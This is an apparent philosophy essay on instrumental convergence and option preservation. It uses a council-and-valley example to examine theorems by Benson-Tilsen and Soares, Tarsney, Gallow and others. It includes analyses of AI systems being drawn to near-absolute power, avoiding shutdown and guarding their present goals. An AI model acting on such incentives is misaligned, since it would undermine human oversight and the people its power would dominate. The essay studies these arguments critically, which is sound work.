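The first case is an agent that does not care what happens in a region. If the region offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region, though another might take none. But if those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

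Their third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Suppose the council's score for the valley varies by at most 3 points, from untouched to completely ruined. Elsewhere, the council can score at most 10 points without the valley's resources and 15 with them. Since 15 is more than 10 + 3, every best plan takes resources from the valley. If the valley's score varied by 6 points, the theorem would no longer apply, and leaving the valley untouched would score 16 points in total, compared with 15 for ruining it.

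A value escapes the pressure to acquire, and so is an exception to premise 1, only if, by its standard, leaving something alone is worth more than using the resources elsewhere. These exceptions become rarer as resources become more useful. If technology keeps making resources more useful, as Bostrom's argument suggests, the gain from exploiting the valley keeps growing. A preserver whose attachment to the valley stays the same will then eventually favor the road by her own values, unless her objection is very strong or absolute.

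The theorems assume that everything in the model is finite and that regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources. They also assume that the agent can foresee the results of every plan and find the best one. The agent scores only the final state, so it can care whether the valley ends up wild but not whether anyone broke a promise to keep it that way. Most importantly for the usefulness reply, Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat resources as "never detrimental", because more of them can only add to what the agent is free to do. This assumes free disposal, so the model can't provide evidence for premise 2.

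Their example, the Bit Universe, makes it easier to see who gains. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can get a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with more weight on some regions than on others.

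If the agent gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to improve, it burns every bit in the region except perhaps one. If it gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in the region and have their own preferences about its bits. Because the energy is useful to the agent whatever its weights, it does not leave the region alone, and the residents are unlikely to get what they want.

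The agent in the Bit Universe also knows its goal from the start, whereas supporters of option preservation do not know theirs. A smaller version of the universe could have one bit in each of two regions, a 1 in the valley and a 0 in the town. The agent can keep the valley's 1, or burn it and use the energy to turn the town's bit into a 1. If the agent has not yet decided which region matters more, it should wait, because burning the bit gives it energy but removes one of the two outcomes it is deciding between.

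### Option sets and gambles

Resources are therefore a reliable gain only if acquiring them rules out nothing that was possible before. Tarsney makes this condition explicit, in a more general setting than the earlier theorems. He uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The earlier theorems assume that agents add up rewards over time or scores over regions, whereas Tarsney's agents can score final outcomes in any way and maximize the expected score.

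A plan for getting through a decision tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery. An agent's option set contains every lottery the agent could bring about from its present position. Tarsney treats having more power as having a larger option set, and considers four meanings of "larger".

Tarsney tests them by imagining a random agent whose goals are entirely unknown. He assumes that any assignment of scores to outcomes is as likely as the same scores in a different order, that no range of scores is impossible, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something. He distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. More power is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent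 if it does so with probability 1. Each grade's condition must hold for every way of generating the agent's scores that satisfies these assumptions.

| Power relation | When position A is more powerful than position B | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's option set contains all of B's, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's option set lies inside A's without touching its edge | Absolute |
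| Permuted inclusion | A's option set contains a copy of B's with the outcomes relabeled, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy of B's option set lies inside A's without touching its edge | Strict |

Under inclusion, A is never worse than B, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done in B. But A may be no better if the agent has no interest in the added options, so the convergence is not absolute. Interiority rules out such ties. If B's best lottery lies away from the edge of A's option set, an agent in A can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in A.

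Permuted inclusion is much less reliable, as an example from Tarsney shows when adapted to the valley. Suppose one path leads to farms with probability 1/2, a reservoir with probability 1/3 and a quarry with probability 1/6. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries. Both have a 1/6 chance of a quarry, but the reservoir has probability 1/2 in one and 2/3 in the other, with farms making up the rest. The path with the choice is more powerful under permuted inclusion, because swapping farms and reservoir turns the single lottery into one of the two. But the choice only determines how much the lottery favors the reservoir, so anyone who prefers farms to the reservoir will take the single lottery, and anyone with the opposite preference will take the other path. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either path.

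Premise 1 is most secure under inclusion and interiority, and Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to satisfying interiority. But he says this idealizes a good deal, and that real choices rarely if ever satisfy either relation, because most actions rule something out. The council's claim would satisfy inclusion if the council could later give up the valley and leave it exactly as it had been. Once the valley has a road, the council can no longer choose a valley without one, so inclusion fails.

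A defender could instead use the permuted relations, under which the claim may still count as an increase in power. But permuted interiority implies only that a random agent is more likely to gain than to lose. A preserver is not a random agent, and a relabeling that replaces wilderness with farms does not help her.

### Ruling out and favoring

Even if nobody objected to acquiring power, people would disagree about which kind to acquire. Ideally, a ranking of positions by power would be convergent, meaning that a random agent is at least as likely to choose one position as another if the first ranks equal or higher, and strictly more likely if the first ranks higher. Tarsney's Proposition 5 states that no ranking of every possible position can meet this condition.

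The proof compares two kinds of partial power, which three outcomes are enough to illustrate. Suppose the valley will become farms, a reservoir or wilderness. Under one agreement with its neighbors, the council could rule out one outcome, and a coin toss would decide between the other two. Under another agreement, it could choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and the other two would have 1/5 each.

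An easily pleased council member scores farms and wilderness at 1 and the reservoir at 0. If she can rule out the reservoir, she is certain to be happy. If she can only favor an outcome, she favors farms or wilderness, but the reservoir still has a 1/5 chance. A hard-to-please member scores wilderness at 1 and everything else at 0. He has a 1/2 chance of getting wilderness if he rules out another outcome, and a 3/5 chance if he favors wilderness.

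| Council member | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Neither power is better for both members, and the difference becomes starker with more outcomes. By Tarsney's general formula, with ten outcomes the hard-to-please member would expect 1/9 from ruling one out and 1/4 from favoring one, while the easily pleased member would expect 1 and 11/12. A random agent might come from a population in which nearly everyone is easily pleased or one in which nearly everyone is hard to please, and if we know nothing about its goals, we have no reason to assume either. So whichever power ranks higher, members of some population would usually choose the other.

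Numerical measures that hide this are easy to invent. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to each set, and averages these probabilities. With three outcomes, the power to rule one out scores 11/16 and the power to favor one scores 13/20. Ruling out therefore appears to be the greater power, even though the hard-to-please member would do better with the power to favor one.

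Asking which power is better on average doesn't help either. Suppose that four in ten citizens are easily pleased and six are hard to please. A majority would choose the power to favor an outcome, but the average score is higher with the power to rule one out (0.70 versus 0.68). Choosing by the average also assumes that different people's scores are comparable.

A civilization that wants to preserve its options can't just gather resources in general. It has to decide how much to spend on preventing particular disasters and how much on being able to bring about particular futures. Prevention is more useful to people who would be content with almost any future that avoided a few catastrophes, while the ability to steer is more useful to people who think only a rare kind of future would be really good. Both groups could agree that resources are useful for almost any goal and still have good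 reason to disagree about how to divide the budget, so choosing what to stockpile involves a choice about values.

### Close to total control

The disagreement shrinks as power approaches its maximum. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery in its option set, so no position could offer it a higher expected score, and the easily pleased and hard-to-please members would both get 1.

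Absolute power is almost certainly out of reach, but Tarsney shows that the argument does not require it. A small change in an agent's option set makes only a small difference to how well the agent can expect to do, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. Suppose the council could give any one of the three outcomes a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please member would expect 0.98, far more than either partial power gave him. The easily pleased member would expect 0.99. She would do very slightly better with the power to rule out the reservoir, but the difference is too small to matter much.

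Tarsney concludes that if future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, most of them will be tempted by it, unless they already expect to do very well or seeking power has very serious drawbacks. But if they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't come close to such power, its usefulness for almost any goal may not help much in predicting what they will do. Seeking power in such a world is risky, and it rules out some things worth having, such as a quiet private life.

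The same result is awkward for the usefulness reply. When a policy gathers a modest amount of power, the kind of power matters a great deal, and different values have reason to want different kinds. That problem almost disappears when the policy gathers nearly all the power there is, because the holder can serve whatever values it later settles on. The reply is therefore strongest as a defense of near-total control, which critics of option preservation fear most. The theorems give less support to a moderate defender who wants humanity to build up a limited reserve than to someone who wants a single authority to take charge of everything.

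Even then, total control is neutral only between the values its holder might adopt. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney observes, though, that power need not come at anyone's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that anyone who asked for something else would get it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

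Some people also object to power itself, whatever it is for. Tarsney grants that if agents can have such an aversion, no form of power is absolutely convergent. He thinks weaker grades of convergence may still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. That may be reasonable for an unknown machine, but it is less so for humanity, because people have told one another a good deal about what they value, including that many of them do not want to live under anyone's total control. Someone with such control could later give it up, but could not bring about a future in which nobody had ever held it.

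## Arguments about the cost of acquiring resources

The theorems mostly compare positions as if an agent could move into either one without sacrifice. In practice, an agent has to act to get resources, and it may dislike what it has to do. Premise 3 of the usefulness reply, that acquiring the resources does not set back any value much, is meant to address this.

### Having and getting

Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish the claim that resources are useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue them. Gallow calls the first the convergent instrumental value thesis and the second the instrumental convergence thesis proper. Their examples involve different drawbacks to pursuing resources. Becoming a billionaire takes time and may not work. A bank robber who is sure to get away loses little time and runs no risk, but has to act against a concern for other people, fairness and the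 law.

People often say that an advanced AI "will be incentivised" to gather resources. Gallow complains that this phrase lets them defend the first thesis and then rely on the second. Defenders of option preservation can make the same mistake.

In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a weaker position or risk disaster for the chance of a stronger one. If the stronger position is better in every direction (the relation he calls interiority), almost any agent will take the risk if it is small enough. How small it must be depends on how much the agent would gain. Suppose a farmer's prospects are worth 0.8 with the valley, 0.5 without it and 0 after a disaster. She should accept any risk below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A neighbor with simpler tastes, whose prospects rise only from 0.50 to 0.51, should refuse any risk above about 2%. A policy with a 10% risk of disaster would therefore be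 good for the farmer and bad for her neighbor, even though the valley is useful to both.

Some people answer that very capable agents could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the costs low without assuming something about the agent's desires. The same applies to predictions that advanced AI will let humanity expand at little cost. Better machines might build the council's road with hardly any labor, but the road itself would still be a cost to the member who objects to it.

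The drawbacks of pursuing resources also depend on the amount pursued. Thorstad hopes to collect a salary every month, as most people do. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and very few seek to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. That nearly everyone pursues some resources is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of pursuing a great many. Premise 3 could be true of acquiring a modest reserve but false of trying to acquire everything within reach.

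### Small worlds and grand worlds

Whether an agent can object to how it got something depends on how we describe the outcomes. Gallow calls a decision a "small world" decision if some outcome could follow from more than one of the available acts. In a "grand world" decision, each outcome includes enough detail to show which act led to it, so no outcome could follow from more than one act.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Suppose Sia can either bring about any outcome for certain or take a gamble that might lead to any of them. In the small-world version, whatever Sia desires, the gamble can't be better than every certain act, because one of those acts gives her the outcome she likes best. In the grand-world version, she might enjoy not knowing what will happen, so she could prefer the gamble. Gallow proves that in any grand-world decision, each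 available act is the single best choice for infinitely many possible desires.

Gallow thinks we should use grand worlds because the real world is one. If Sia's passion is calculating the digits of pi, we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would rather keep calculating than stop to gather resources.

This choice of description matters a great deal for premise 2, the assumption of free disposal. Suppose the council can take the valley without changing anything in it, and can later give it back exactly as it was. In a small-world description, the valley ends up wild whether the council returns it or never takes it. After taking the valley, the council's option set is then wilderness, farms and a reservoir. This set contains everything the council could have had by leaving the valley alone, so taking it cannot leave anyone worse off.

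In a grand-world description, "wild, and never taken" and "wild, after the council took it and gave it back" are different outcomes. Every plan that starts with taking the valley leads with probability 1 to an outcome in which the council took it, and every plan that starts with leaving it alone leads with probability 1 to an outcome in which the council did not. No outcome is of both kinds, so the two option sets share no lotteries, and neither can contain the other.

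Someone might score "wild, and never taken" at 1 and everything else at 0. Leaving the valley alone gives her 1, but taking it gives her 0 even if the council hands it straight back, so free disposal fails for her. Unlike the objection about the road, this one doesn't depend on physical damage, so better technology for restoring valleys would not answer it.

The proof has limits, though, because an outcome could also include details that hardly anyone cares about, such as which pen the mayor used to sign the claim. Free disposal still holds for everybody who is indifferent between the two histories of the wild valley, which may be most people. But whether it holds depends on what people value, so it is not a general truth about resources.

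Exceptions may also be uncommon among random rankings. In the small-world version, no ranking of the three outcomes makes taking the valley worse than leaving it. The grand-world version has four outcomes, and "never taken" comes first in a quarter of the rankings. As in the earlier counts, that share shrinks as the council gains more possible uses for the valley.

### Random desires in a single decision

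Gallow asks what Sia would choose if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires, and sets three conditions for such a sample. First, the expected score for how well an outcome satisfies Sia's desires must be the same for every outcome. Second, her actual score for an outcome must be as likely to be a given amount above that expected score as the same amount below it. Third, her scores for some outcomes must give no information about her scores for the others.

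Under these conditions, in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first of two acts as the second. This is Gallow's Proposition 3, and it holds in small worlds as well as grand ones, because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image that reverses any preference between the two acts. Suppose the council can leave the valley wild, or claim it and let a coin toss decide between farms and a reservoir. Someone who scores farms at 0.9, the reservoir at 0.5 and wilderness at 0.4 expects 0.7 from claiming the valley and 0.4 from leaving it. Reflecting each score around 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so someone with the mirror-image desires expects 0.3 from claiming it and 0.6 from leaving it.

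With three or more acts, one can be more likely than the others to be the best. But in a grand-world decision with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

The first of the three biases Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, Gallow also assumes that Sia's scores for the outcomes all follow the same bell curve. An act with one certain result is then more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, because the value of an act with many possible results is an average of their scores and is usually near the middle. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, which is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss.

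The effect can be small. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain result and two acts that each amount to a coin toss, she picks the certain one about 37% of the time and each of the others a little under 32% of the time.

Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind may well leave more to chance, because it can't easily predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. Reflection also makes later choices hard to predict. A council that claims the valley and plans to think for ten years before deciding can't say now how it will vote, while the result of giving the valley to a trust is fairly predictable. So a bias toward leaving less to chance, if it matters at all, may count slightly against keeping options open.

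### Plans with later choices

The council's claim is attractive mainly because the council can choose again later, which a one-off decision doesn't allow. Gallow's other two biases appear when Sia faces a series of choices.

In a game called Take or Wait?, Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it or wait. The game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, so if her desires are random, she will usually wait on the first day. This assumes she is a "resolute" agent, which picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want at each later stage and works backwards. It also tends to wait, because it takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the best of the other nine. Either way, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

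This supports option preservation. But Sia keeps her options in this game by acquiring nothing, because only taking a prize ends her choices.

Gallow also denies that the bias amounts to a wish for self-preservation, using the example of Russian roulette. At each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play with a one-in-six chance of death, and if she survives, she faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, because she can stop safely at any one of the ten rounds or never stop. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, so a resolute Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan will play at least once with probability 10/11. She is drawn to the possibility of further choices, even when they are not guaranteed.

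It is also not obvious that getting rid of rivals would give an agent more to choose between, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. And an agent can be biased towards an act but still be very unlikely to choose it. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. If she cares about both the prize and whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes: the first prize with her old desires, the second prize with her old desires, and the first prize with new desires. Keeping her desires lets her choose between the first two outcomes, while changing them leads to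 the third. If her scores for the outcomes are random, each outcome is equally likely to be her favorite, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

The same reasoning that makes it attractive to keep options open therefore makes it unattractive to let one's values change. This is awkward for anyone who wants to keep options open until reflection has revised their values. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. A preserver who comes to favour farming has made no mistake about means before or after she changed her mind. Even if rationality doesn't require agents to guard their goals, they may still do so. Sia also knows what she wants, while people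 who plan to reflect are unsure, so they may see a change in their values as a discovery.

Keeping an option also helps an agent only if it can rely on its later choices. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has given her 100 if it foresaw that she would later give one back, and nothing otherwise. If she finds out what it predicted, she will see no point in giving one back, so she should expect to have received nothing. A sophisticated Sia will therefore give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, give one back, and end up with 9. A resolute Sia would stick to the plan of giving one back and end up with 99. The situation is contrived, but an agent that can't rely on its later choices may give up a lot to avoid learning more before it chooses, even though learning more is the purpose of preserving options.

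One objection to Gallow's argument came from a reader of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. The reader imagined a world that lasts a million turns, in which an agent can nudge some feature by 0.01 each turn. The agent could instead spend the first turn improving its technology, then nudge the feature by 0.1 each turn after that. Proposition 3 implies that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement.

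Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other in such a case. More plans begin with the move that gains power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and it was hard to tell which effect would be stronger. The reader then proposed a version in which nothing was left to chance and every path had the same number of actions, so that neither bias would apply.

The reader's argument seems stronger here. The improved technology expands what the agent can achieve in almost every respect, and it takes one turn in a million. So letting outcomes record their histories doesn't defeat premise 1 by itself. If desires are random and the future is long, few agents will care enough about the first step to give up everything that follows from it, though it is much less clear that this is true of people.

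### Which values count

Thorstad doubts that we can predict what agents will do by counting possible goals. One argument starts from a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which implies that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

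Someone who trusts the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. That person could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that answer, but giving it means abandoning the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, which relied on counting states and ignoring what they are like.

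The council could change the result for the valley in the same way. When the choice was between a road, which could lead to farms or a reservoir, and a trust, which would keep the valley wild, two-thirds of rankings favored the road. If the council divides the wild valley into 98 outcomes, according to which of 98 oaks falls first, the trust has 98 of the 100 outcomes and 98% of rankings favor it, though nothing about the valley has changed. To avoid this, we have to decide which differences between outcomes to count. People with different values will decide differently, and a birdwatcher may care very much which oak falls first.

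Thorstad's other argument is that the rearranged goals Turner and colleagues use to define "most" matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose an agent's scores make it prefer to shut itself down. Most rearrangements of those scores would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the scores it has. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and scoring helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad was never likely to become that person.

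Adding more crimes to the options doesn't raise the risk that Thorstad would become a criminal. If blackmail scores −150 and murder −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four scores to the four acts, and a crime gets the highest score in 18 of them, but this doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

Both objections were meant for predictions about AI systems, but they may do more damage to the usefulness reply. A policy is nearly neutral in effect if it leaves no value much worse off, and the values that matter are those people hold now or might reach through reflection. It is mathematically possible for people to want the valley covered in exactly 41 layers of gravel, but any gain to them from the council's claim would not compensate the preserver who loses by it. Even if a theorem shows that such people are the majority of possible people, we learn little about whether the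 policy is fair to the town's citizens.

Defenders can reasonably answer part of this by noting that reflection may lead to values nobody has thought of yet, so counting only present opinions would be too narrow. But people's values change through argument and experience. A preserver might come to care about farming after a famine, but she is unlikely to wake up with her scores for wilderness and quarries swapped. A commenter on Gallow's draft makes the related point that the only non-arbitrary way to weight machines' goals is by how often training actually produces them. For people, the corresponding weights would come from the values they have and how those values tend to change.

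Those weights might favor the reply, because humans need food, shelter and medicine, and a random sample of desires would include no such needs. Another comment on the draft is that people should value similar outcomes similarly, contrary to Gallow's third condition. If so, most people who like the valley wild may hardly mind that the council once owned it. But this correlation between the values of similar outcomes also works against the reply when a preserver dislikes every plan that needs a road. Thorstad's objections remove the support that counting seemed to give premise 1, but they leave open whether evidence about actual people would support it better.

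### Ignorance about human values

Tarsney argues that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. These possibilities roughly cancel out, so power's usefulness can still make seeking it more likely than avoiding it. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

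Option preservation would not be neutral between values even if we knew nothing about which values people held. Suppose a town claims a valley whose usefulness adds 0.1 to every citizen's score. Half the citizens also enjoy the town's new power, which adds another 0.3 to their scores, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 0.3. The first half gains 0.4 and the second half loses 0.2. The average gain is 0.1, so an observer who picked a citizen at random would expect the claim to help that person, even though it leaves half the town worse off. Attraction and aversion can cancel out in a forecast about one unknown agent, but one person's gain does not offset another person's loss.

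The likelihood of attraction or aversion also depends on the amount of power. If Thorstad is right about salaries and world domination, people mostly welcome a moderate amount, and more of them object as the amount grows. This is a problem for the usefulness reply, because the theorems support it best near total control, where aversion is probably strongest.

We know less about what people would want after long reflection. Some who dislike power now may decide that they were only afraid of its misuse, and others may conclude that no one should hold so much of it, even with good intentions. Defenders can fairly say that we don't know which view would prevail, but the council has to act before anyone finds out.

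### Better than what?

So far we have assumed that we know what it means for resources to help with a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that arguments for instrumental convergence depend on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that they fail on the best available accounts of promotion. Sharadin counts Rawls's primary goods as an earlier and more optimistic use of the same idea.

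The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline. One candidate for the baseline is the goal's likelihood if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does.

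Another possible baseline is the goal's probability just before the agent acts. Artie, who now has the job, wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious, and is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish sporadically and 2% likely never to publish, so his overall chance of tenure before he decides is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower that to 75%, so on this account it would count against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance than never publishing.

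Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Likewise, for almost any goal, seeking an enormous amount of resources is better than seeking none, but for many goals it is no better than seeking a moderate amount. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to belong to the middle class is better off without the million. Agents seldom have to choose between an enormous amount and nothing, and Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income could spare them that choice.

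Bostrom might object that an agent with plenty of resources can always use some to become a little more certain that it has met its goal, as the agent in his example does when it makes 32 paperclips and counts them again. Sharadin replies that even for goals that always leave a use for more resources, such as calculating the digits of pi, having more can be useful when pursuing more is not. Seeking an enormous amount is harder than seeking a moderate amount, and it can fail in worse ways. This seems right for most agents today, but less so for an agent that could expand with almost no effort or opposition.

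On another account, an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. If the goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which somebody has counted 99% of them is closer to it than a world in which they have counted half. Owning more energy doesn't bring the world closer, because energy isn't part of the goal. This account seems too narrow to settle the matter alone, since earning a dollar to buy gum doesn't make the world more like one with gum in it either. Its defenders usually combine it with an account based on likelihood, which again requires a comparison.

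The usefulness reply also depends on what claiming a resource is compared with. If the neighbors would otherwise dig a quarry in the valley, claiming it may well serve the farmer, the dam-builder and the preserver alike. But suppose the alternative is an agreement with the neighbors that nobody will touch the valley for ten years. Claiming it then serves the farmer and the dam-builder better only if they gain more from ownership than from a decade without a quarrel, and it serves the preserver worse than the pact would. Unless the pact is impossible or the neighbors would break it, defenders of the reply have to show that claiming the valley is better than the pact, not only better than losing the valley, and the fact that valleys are generally useful doesn't show this.

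## Cases in which acquisition itself does the damage

The citizen who scores "wild, and never taken" at 1 and everything else at 0 is invented, but some real people come close to her. They care about land that nobody has altered, or about not living at another person's mercy. Others believe that some ways of getting things are wrong however well the holder uses them later, and medieval Franciscan friars vowed to own nothing. For such people, the harm may happen when someone acquires the resources. Discarding them afterwards would then be too late, contrary to premise 2, and acquiring them would be bad by these people's values from the start, contrary to premise 3.

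### Land that nobody has altered

The philosopher Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), imagines a company that wants to mine beach sand for the mineral rutile. Mining would destroy the dunes, but the company promises to put them back afterwards and argues that any loss of value is therefore temporary. Elliot calls this claim the restoration thesis and rejects it, even assuming that nobody could tell the new dunes from the old ones.

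Elliot argues that a thing's value depends partly on how it came to be. Suppose the local council wants to lay sewer pipes where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and offers him a replica that would fool the best experts. He might think the replica better than nothing, but he would not accept it as full compensation. If a thief secretly swapped a real Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner would lose something valuable even if nobody noticed. Elliot thinks wilderness has this kind of value because of its unbroken connection with the past, which mining and replanting would interrupt.

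A council that builds farms in the valley and later restores the forest has not put things back as they were. Andrew Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison of restored nature with forged art. This gives the council only limited support, because Light distinguishes restoration that repairs past damage from malicious restoration, which people offer to justify doing damage. A promise to restore the valley, made to get permission for the road, is malicious in this sense.

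However, Elliot objects much less to owning wilderness than to using it. He considers the objection that wilderness is already an artefact wherever it survives only because of park boundaries and bans on mining. He answers that a boundary leaves the land inside it as it was, and that preventing damage is different from repairing it. The council could therefore claim the valley, post wardens along its edge and give up the claim ten years later without reducing the value Elliot cares about. He also accepts that transforming a barren landscape into a richer one may be good, and that other values may sometimes outweigh naturalness.

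This allows the reply that resources can be used for protection. If the valley has ten stretches and, as before, an even chance of a quarry that would ruin them all, a preserver can expect five to survive on average. If the council's road ruins two stretches but keeps the quarry out, eight are certain to survive. Anyone who only wants as much wild land as possible should therefore welcome the road.

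But the value of wildness may not add up stretch by stretch. Elliot quotes an official inquiry into sand mining on Fraser Island in Australia, which concluded that even successful replanting would not save "the overall impression of a wild, uncultivated island refuge". Someone who cares about that impression might score ten untouched stretches at 1 and eight at 0. Her expected score falls from 0.5 to 0 when the council builds the road, even though the council has saved eight stretches.

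Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, describe a similar trade on a cosmic scale. They imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do its own moral reasoning, and ask what humans should wish for. They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life from Earth, and rearranging the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They think both sides would give up very little, since the preserved region could include the whole Milky Way and still leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for improvement. Life on Earth has also had little to do with anything beyond the solar system, apart from five interstellar probes and some astronomy.

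The bargain works because the two sides value galaxies differently. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who wants to put as many of them as possible to good use gives up a billionth of what she wants by sparing the Milky Way, and someone who mainly loves the living Earth keeps nearly everything he cares about. But under the same bargain, a third person who valued every untouched galaxy equally would keep only one in a billion of those within reach.

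Baum and Owe consider her view and reject it. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be an improvement, and infer that turning dead planets into Earths would be good. Many people would agree, but this is the kind of judgment between values that option preservation is supposed to postpone. Some of their variations are more accommodating. One adds reserves around other places of special significance, and another divides the cosmos among people with different moral views.

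They also mention postponing the whole decision, without judging whether that would be wise. A defender of option preservation could combine the two ideas by setting aside generous reserves now and leaving everything else untouched until people have thought further. This would suit preservers, because later generations could still use an untouched galaxy, but nobody could restore a used one to Elliot's satisfaction. It would also mean holding resources without using them, though Bostrom called resources useful because technology can turn them into other things.

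A reserve also depends on its neighbors leaving it alone. Baum and Owe acknowledge that if the boundary failed, the value inside might be lost too. Even if it held forever, the people inside might object to their position.

### Power that nobody uses

According to Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the people inside the reserve would be unfree even if the holder of everything outside it were entirely kind and never interfered, because they could live as they wished only as long as the holder let them. Pettit is a prominent defender of republicanism, a tradition that understands freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to another's will.

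Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. The Roman example was a slave with a kindly master, and a modern one is an employee whose boss may fire anybody for any reason. Even if the boss is generous and would rather not have this power, the employee still depends on the boss's continued goodwill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a colony that its imperial rulers mostly neglect. The colonists rebel, win independence and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, independence has made them less free, which many people find hard to believe. Republicans can say that the colonists are freer because nobody now rules them unilaterally.

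On this view, acquiring power over people harms them as soon as the holder has it. Giving it up later ends the domination but does not cancel the years those people spent under it, so premise 2 fails for as long as the holder keeps the power. The flexibility that makes influence attractive to someone with unsettled values is also close to what Pettit objects to, because someone who can use influence over other people for any purpose can interfere with them at will.

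Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, a holder who was certain to remain benevolent would do no harm. Republicans answer that making a master better does not make him less of a master. But even if the critics are right, nobody living under the power of an option-preserving holder can know what it will want later, because it is supposed to reflect and perhaps change its values.

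Freedom from domination is also only one of the things that matter. Children live under their parents' power, and few people would abolish family life to free them from it, though most think that giving children legal rights was an improvement. Similarly, someone might reasonably accept a period of domination to avoid extinction. The domination would still be a loss to that person, which contradicts premise 3.

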